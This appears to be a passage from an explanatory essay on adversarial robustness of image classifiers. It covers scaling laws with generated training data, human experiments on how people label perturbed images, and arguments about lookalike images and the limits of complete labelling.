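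Yang and colleagues measured class distances that are consistent with this assumption but do not prove it. Ten attack steps also test only a few of the variants, so the network may still misclassify others.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated ones

Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust learning. In 2019, two teams, led by Jonathan Uesato and Yair Carmon, tested whether extra images need human labels. Both took unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, used a classifier to label them, and added them to adversarial training. Some of these labels must have been wrong, but the images still improved robustness. Carmon's team added 500,000 images and beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

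From 2021, researchers replaced these pictures with images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. A diffusion model can produce a picture of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. By 2023, training sets had grown to 50 million generated images, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had reached about 71%.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how much the generated images contribute. They trained the same vision transformer for the same number of steps on different mixtures of CIFAR-10's own images and 50 million generated ones.

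| Share of generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The generated images raised accuracy under attack by about 17 percentage points, and a network trained only on them did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. The diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, so this gain required no new human labels.

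### A scaling law for robust accuracy

To test how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality by using three generators with different numbers of denoising steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero if they match. The generators' FID scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

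They then fitted a formula for a network's loss under attack, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

L = A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E·(1 + FID)^ε

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. Because ε is positive, worse images raise it. The negative ζ means adding images helps less when their quality is poor. The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it.

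To turn the loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

The table applies both formulas to their largest network, which had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats.

| Size of network and training set | Best generator (FID 1.65) | Perfect generator (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 74% | 78% |
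| Both 1,000 times larger | 82% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Making both the model and the training set 1,000 times larger takes a million times as much computing and raises accuracy on adversarial examples by eight or nine percentage points. Perfect training images would raise it by about four points at the current model and dataset sizes.

The largest network trained on 500 million images, drawn with repeats from 300 million generated images and some CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous AutoAttack record was 71.07%. Part of the improvement came from dividing the computing budget better between network size and training data. According to the formula, the two should grow at about the same rate, and earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their data.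 With the same training budget, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while an earlier one with 267 million had reached 70.69%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this method would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match people, even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times as much computing as their largest network used, and it would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

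### Images that no longer fit their labels

The predicted limit of 90% could come from a fault in the formula, or some of the attacked images might be impossible to match to their original labels. To find out, three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. The people chose among the ten classes, rated their confidence as high or low, and later labelled the unattacked versions.

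On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified about 44% correctly. If people also classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the formula.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, which they call deceptive, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had turned a horse into what looked like a dog. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object. The 10,000 test images therefore divide roughly as follows:

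| Result under attack | Images |
|---|---|
| Network gives the original label | 7,371 |
| Network is wrong about a valid image | 1,902 |
| Network and most people agree on a different label | 284 |
| Image shows no clear object | 443 |

Corrupted-instance risk counts the images in the last three rows as errors. Under error-region risk, the network's answers on the 284 deceptive images would probably be correct, and the 443 ambiguous images have no correct label. But the 1,902 valid images, 19% of the test set, would still count as errors. Relabelling the attacked images would therefore remove only a small part of the measured failures.

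When Bartoldson and colleagues leave out the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. This figure may be too high, because an attacker who had to keep each image recognisable might still find successful perturbations for some of those excluded.

The match between the two figures near 90% could also be a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people withstand attacks designed for them. The people did only about 25% better on the unattacked versions, so they got roughly 300 to 400 of those wrong too. Perhaps a third of their errors on the attacked images were therefore not caused by the attack. All three people were researchers on the project, and the study covers one network.

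Invalid images can also appear during training. In one example, the ten-step training attack changed an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network was trained to label as a horse. These wrong labels come from copying the original image's label to the altered image, so collecting more images does not remove them.

### The current record and its cost

RobustBench is a leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. In July 2026, its top CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The network is a WideResNet the same size as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one, with an added step called MeanSparse that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The newest CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so progress there has slowed or moved elsewhere. Wu and colleagues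 reached 74.97% with a vision transformer, with a higher ordinary accuracy of 95.76%.

Without an attack, the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 is right 99.5% of the time, about six percentage points more often than the most robust one. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design, or of a similar design if no figure for the same one was available.

| Dataset | Budget | Mean ordinary accuracy of robust networks | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
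|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The generated images have improved robustness and reduced this loss of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks at 8/255 average 93.65% ordinary accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98.

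### Larger models and other kinds of attack

Experiments on text also give some support to Christiano's point about capacity. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarially training language models of several sizes to recognise spam, with the goal of keeping the attacker's success rate at or below 10% while losing at most two percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Larger models needed less additional computing to reach this target, as a proportion of the computing used for their initial training. But no model reached it when the training used a weaker attack that inserts random tokens.

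*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that using more compute at inference can improve a model's performance on ordinary inputs without improving it on adversarial ones. The extra compute did help against attacks when training had already enabled the model to follow security instructions on adversarial inputs.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models that other teams had trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after a change. For a training set of x images, the average rate followed

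success rate = 55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(x)

in percent. The formula gives about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, so 18,000 times as much data removes just over a third of the failures. A similar formula for model size gives a drop of 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Larger models tend to have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59, so each formula includes some of the other's effect.

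The choice of images also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of only 10.3%, and models with about 155 times as much training data barely matched it. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this partly to DINOv2's carefully selected images. Many models trained on captioned web images did worse than their training set size would suggest.

Most of these attacks are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the attacker does not search for the worst change within a small budget. They include random changes, blur and other corruptions, artistic versions of objects, and patterns of shapes laid over the image. The results therefore mainly show how models handle unusual pictures, and a model can do well on this test but still fail under a targeted attack. Qwen3-VL, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar fooled, also learned from a very large collection of images.

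Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a network on images covered with coloured geometric patterns. It became more robust to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours, so training on labelled examples of one kind of altered image did not make it robust to every other kind.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

A network trained on photographs has to classify every possible image, including random static. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that adversarial examples exist because networks confidently assign far too many of these images to each class. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" fill nearly all of the space of possible images, some of them must lie close to any picture of a dog.

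For each class, they studied the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. They collected samples from this set as follows:

1. Start with an image of random static.
2. Change the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the class.
3. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes 90%.

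They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples are uncorrelated between directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this equals k. Variances of 4, 4 and 0.1 give about 2.05, because the samples vary little in the third direction.

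| Network | Dimensions of the image space | Participation ratio of the network's set | Participation ratio of natural images in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Another measure, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the network's sets.

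CLIP was trained to match images with captions on hundreds of millions of examples. Salvatore and colleagues studied the sets of images that match a caption in CLIP much more strongly than real photographs do. The set for a caption of meaningless letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like static. Ordinary training on a huge collection had not made these sets small.

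A simple model shows why the number of dimensions could matter. For a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image is at least about

(D − d)/6

With D = 3,072, this is about 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. The ellipsoid's limited size adds to the distance. In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d increased to 3,072.

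Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from those sets. The sets of the most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had ratios of 80 to 140, and some samples from them were recognisable as animals. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had sets with ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000, and samples from them still looked like noise.

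Some of this correlation may come from the method. Static varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to the static is enough to raise the network's probability above 90%, so the samples stay almost pure static and have a high participation ratio. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give a probability of only 60–70% to test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give at least 95%.

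A set with many dimensions doesn't always make a classifier fragile on natural images either. The classifier described earlier for uniformly dark and bright grey images assigns about half of all random static to each class, so both of its sets spread over nearly all 3,072 dimensions, yet it is very robust on the images it was designed for. So dimension can't explain fragility without some information about where the natural images lie.

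These results do show a gap in the training labels. CIFAR-10 has no label for static, and adding more photographs or generated images does not create one. A complete table would give images of static Tramèr and colleagues' "garbage" label, and a network that had learned the table would no longer classify them as cats.

### Extrapolating to unlimited data

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula includes a constant for the loss that remains with unlimited data, so the existence of a limit is partly an assumption, and the training runs only provide an estimate of its value. A more complicated formula, in which poor images reduce the benefit of adding more, gives a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images. By the same conversion, that lowers the limit from 90% to 87%.

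The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain at this point. By the first formula, even the largest run with the best generator had a loss of about 0.73, so the 90% figure depends on the straight line continuing well beyond the data. The line can't continue all the way to a loss of zero, where it would give an accuracy of 126%.

The formula's constants apply to one type of network and one way of training it. For a WideResNet about as large as Wu and colleagues' best vision transformer, the formula gives an accuracy of about 69% with 50 million generated images, but the transformer reached 74.97%. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that training uses each image once, while Wu and colleagues repeated images many times. Still, it suggests that changing the method can raise accuracy as much as a very large increase in data.

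The newer results also make one theoretical limit look doubtful. Zhang and Sun calculated that no classifier could exceed a robust accuracy of 67.5% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. The best network reaches 75.28% at 8/255, and its robust accuracy cannot be lower at 2/255 because every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. AutoAttack can miss successful perturbations, but it would have to miss them on nearly 8% of the test images for the calculated limit to hold.

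In these experiments, unlimited data means unlimited natural images, with each label copied to all of an image's neighbours. If some of the copied labels are wrong, the curve levels off below 100% for that reason alone. So even a perfectly accurate curve can't be used to predict the result of training on the correct label for every perturbed image.

The experiments do not settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Larger networks and training sets have made classifiers more robust, as Christiano expected, but the computation required has risen rapidly. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is enormous but finite, and it only covers matching human performance on a benchmark. Yudkowsky's prediction was about errors that a powerful intelligence could find. A network could withstand all four attacks in AutoAttack on every test image and still have such errors.

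## Experiments on how people label perturbed images

The correct label for a photograph is, in practice, the one people give it. A complete table of labels would therefore consist of people's answers, including those for images an attacker has altered. Several teams have tested how much small alterations change those answers.

Testing whether perturbed images fool people requires a standard by which people can be wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if an error meant any disagreement with people, people could never make one. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have answers that don't depend on what people say. An altered photograph has no such independent standard, because it no longer shows a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues therefore counted an answer as wrong if it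 differed from the label people gave the unaltered image, as in corrupted-instance risk.

### Brief viewing

Elsayed and colleagues asked 38 people to choose between two labels for each image: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. To make the perturbations, the researchers added a layer to each of ten networks to blur the image roughly as the eye does, then attacked all ten at once. They limited the perturbations to an l-infinity distance of 32/255, which is large enough for people to notice.

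As a control, the experiment used the same perturbations turned upside down before they were added to the images. A flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones fooled those networks 57–89% of the time.

Most people also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants. It estimates that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

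In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that had been perturbed toward "dog". They chose the attacker's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than make the images harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still give perturbed images their original labels. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this by showing 50 online participants images of cats and dogs. Without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% for upright perturbations and 8.9% for flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that perturbations this large may hide details people need to tell the animals apart.

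### Smaller perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255, which are closer to those in attacks on networks. In each of three experiments, about 390 people compared two versions of the same picture with no time limit. For example, one version of an omelette picture might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some rounds people had to choose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who simply preferred the clearer picture would choose the same version in both cases.

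At a budget of 2/255, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations matched them 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, people matched them about 56% of the time.

These choices show a slight bias between two versions of an image, a much weaker effect than a change of label. When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. Perturbations of this kind would therefore change few labels in a table made by people.

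People's choices also depended on which network made the perturbations. When people compared perturbations from a vision transformer and a convolutional network, they more often said the transformer's version looked like the target class. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects when they showed people images made by attacking adversarially trained networks. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

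The largest budget in the main comparisons was an l2 distance of 30. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that changes each colour value by about 20 of its 256 levels. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same l2 measure. At a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category, but perturbations made with a standard network had very little effect.

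The effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the same study, reports that people made errors on 11.6% of unaltered images and 13.4% of images with random changes within the same size limit. Random noise is therefore a poor way to find changes that make people mislabel images, just as it is a poor way to find a network's errors.

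Gaziv and colleagues also perturbed images toward a chosen category. People picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The figure was 55% for ordinary photographs from the internet and social media. Blending in part of a real picture from the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect.

At a perturbation budget of 20, the share of changed answers stayed about the same as viewing time increased to 800 milliseconds. The study did not test unlimited viewing.

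If people's answers in this experiment are the correct labels, most images have a differently labelled image within a distance of 30. A complete table of those answers would then have a very high corrupted-instance risk at that distance, although its error-region risk would be zero. If the original labels are still correct, people mislabelled the perturbed images, and the table would contain their mistakes. The experiment cannot show which labels are correct, because people are the only source of labels.

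People chose the attacker's target 10% of the time only when the l2 budget reached about 9. The usual limit for testing networks on ImageNet, 4/255 per value, allows an l2 change of at most about 6, so perturbations of this kind within that limit probably leave most human labels unchanged.

### When people change their answer but the network does not

A small change can also alter the label people give while a network keeps its original answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, made such images from MNIST digits without using any classifier's predictions:

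1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Shift, rotate, stretch and resize the training images of other digits, and find the one closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Divide the pixels that differ between the two into patches.
4. Copy only the patches needed to make the 8 look like a 3.

One set of altered digit images differed from the originals in an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. In a second set, every pixel value was moved toward its value in an image of a different digit, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled 100 images from each set. Their most common answer differed from the original label for 55 images in the first set and 21 in the second. Almost everyone labelled the unaltered digits correctly.

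The table shows how often several classifiers agreed with people's new labels on those 55 and 21 images. ABS is a classifier that compares an image with a learned model of each digit.

| Classifier | Unaltered digits | A few pixels changed | Every value changed by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99% | 54% | 0% |
| ABS | 99% | 58% | 0% |
| ABS with black-and-white inputs | 99% | 47% | 0% |
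| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 99% | 56% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, l2 | 99% | 27% | 5% |
| Defence against changes to a few pixels | 99% | 38% | 0% |

The defence against changes to a few pixels did worse than the standard network on those changes, though only by about nine images. The last column is weaker evidence about the effect of robust training, because the standard network also failed on all 21 images.

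In a follow-up, Tramèr and colleagues also made certifiably robust networks misclassify images by making small changes that altered the label people gave. If people call an altered image a 5 and the certificate guarantees that the network still answers 3, the network is certain to get that image wrong.

### Why labelling a ball by its centre teaches errors

Adversarial training gives each image's label to every input within the perturbation budget, so it labels a 5 as a 3 if the 5 lies within the budget of a 3. A network that learns this rule perfectly will get the 5 wrong.

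Jacobsen and colleagues' results show that at least 21 of their 100 digits had an image within an l-infinity distance of 0.3 that people most often gave another label. A network with perfect robust accuracy on these 100 digits at that distance would give each of those images the original digit's label, so its error-region risk would be at least 21%. With a robust accuracy of 95%, the risk would still be at least 16%, because the network could fail on at most five of the 21 digits.

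The distances Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST images seemed to allow perturbations of up to 0.37, but the measurements did not include altered digits like these.

A smaller radius would avoid some of these conflicts, but no single radius suits every image. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. One change with an l2 size of 24.3 is almost invisible, while another of 23.2 leaves only the strawberry. A classifier whose label must stay the same under every change of up to 24.3 has to keep labelling the photograph "tennis ball" after the ball has been removed.

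Labelling each altered image separately would remove the false labels, but the network would then have to change its answer for some perturbations within the allowed budget. Its robust accuracy, measured against the original labels, would fall even though more of its answers would be correct.

### Images that observers cannot tell apart

Kamberov showed in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) that a classifier sometimes cannot meet even the weaker requirement of giving the same label to images that look identical to people. Two inputs are Doppelgängers if an observer, in a given situation, cannot tell them apart. The definition does not use pixel distance, and it is stricter than the usual idea of an adversarial example, since people can often see that an image has changed but would still give it the same label.

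Image A may look the same as image B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. Suppose a chain of images starts with a cat and ends with a dog, and each image looks the same as the one before it. Any classifier that labels both ends correctly must change its label somewhere along the chain, so it gives different labels to two neighbouring images that observers cannot tell apart.

Kamberov's example uses Weber's law. Under this law, people notice a difference in brightness only when it exceeds a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 2%, people can easily distinguish a brightness of 100 from one of 200, but 36 steps of about 1.94% lead from 100 to 200, and nobody can see any single step. A classifier that labels 100 "dim" and 200 "bright" must change its label at at least one of these steps.

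The argument probably applies to photographs too. Suppose nobody can tell two images apart when each colour value differs by at most one of its 256 levels. Changing each value by at most one level per step can turn any photograph of a cat into any photograph of a dog of the same size in at most 255 steps. A table might label the blended images in the middle "unclear", but the label would still have to change from "cat" to "unclear" between two images that nobody can tell apart.

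Complete labelling cannot prevent this, because the table of labels is itself a classifier. Its error-region risk can be zero, but its prediction-change risk is always above zero if inputs near a boundary between labels can occur and the attacker may swap any input for one that looks the same.

The argument guarantees only one such pair in each chain, and the share of inputs affected may be small. If brightness levels are spread evenly between 1 and 10 and the label changes at 5, only the 2.2% of inputs between about 4.90 and 5.10 have a lookalike with the other label.

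Kamberov also proved that a classifier can use more than one label without giving lookalikes different labels if the possible inputs fall into groups that no chain of lookalikes connects. Each group must get a single label, so three groups allow at most three labels. Natural photographs might form such groups, since blends of cats and dogs rarely occur, but an attacker can create the missing blends.

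In these well-defined problems, a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Suppose each input's lookalikes make up at least 1% of its class, and a classifier mislabels less than 1% of every class. The errors are then too few to include all of an input's lookalikes, so every misclassified input has a correctly classified lookalike. Kamberov concludes that such a classifier can become more robust only by becoming more accurate. For photographs, the lookalikes of one image are surely a much smaller share of its class, so a classifier would need far higher accuracy for this argument to apply.

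### People are still harder to fool

One objection to comparing people with networks is that people resist most of these attacks. Perturbations with a budget of 2/255 barely influenced their choices. Even when robust networks were used to generate the perturbations, Gaziv and colleagues found that misleading people as often as a similar network typically took a perturbation about twice as large.

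Some earlier evidence that people and networks make the same mistakes was also weak. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks varied greatly across participants and images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few answers available. When the study controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues later avoided part of this problem by using subtle perturbations of natural images and asking opposite questions about the same pair of images.

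However, the comparison favours people, because nobody can compute which change would most mislead a human brain. Experimenters instead design images to mislead networks and test them on people. Gaziv and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds on how easily people can be misled. Elsayed and colleagues note that either people with unlimited time may be truly robust, or attacks designed for networks may not work on them.

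The experiments show that standard networks fail on many images that people label easily. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same for a robust network. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people do better because they learn from richer experience than still images, use their vision for many tasks, perceive objects in three dimensions, and have brains with many feedback connections. Labelling more still images would not give a network any of these.

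### Asking people for the missing labels

A training program could ask people to label each perturbed image instead of copying the label from the original image. Wei Dai questioned the cost of this in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, noting that current methods need a great many examples. If each worker labelled 200 images, as in the CIFAR-10H study, it would take 2.5 million workers to give one label to each of the 500 million images used to train Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network.

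Dai also worries that the questions may include inputs that people misjudge. Dai was considering an AI system that learns from people how good a situation is, and found the idea "scary" if human values have adversarial examples. A program that searches for inputs where its predictions differ from people's answers will find its own mistakes, but it may also find inputs that people get wrong, and it would then learn the human mistakes as correct labels.

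The essay treats Gaziv and colleagues' results as a sign that adversarial training can bring networks close to human perception, while Dai's comment treats them as evidence that people are not fully robust either. Both can be true, but the experiment tested quick judgements about animals, so it is only weak evidence about careful judgements of values.

Asking several people would not necessarily solve the problem. Gaziv and colleagues' participants chose the attacker's target 60% of the time on average, so a majority vote would probably label many of those images as the target. More time and discussion might help, but would make each label more expensive.
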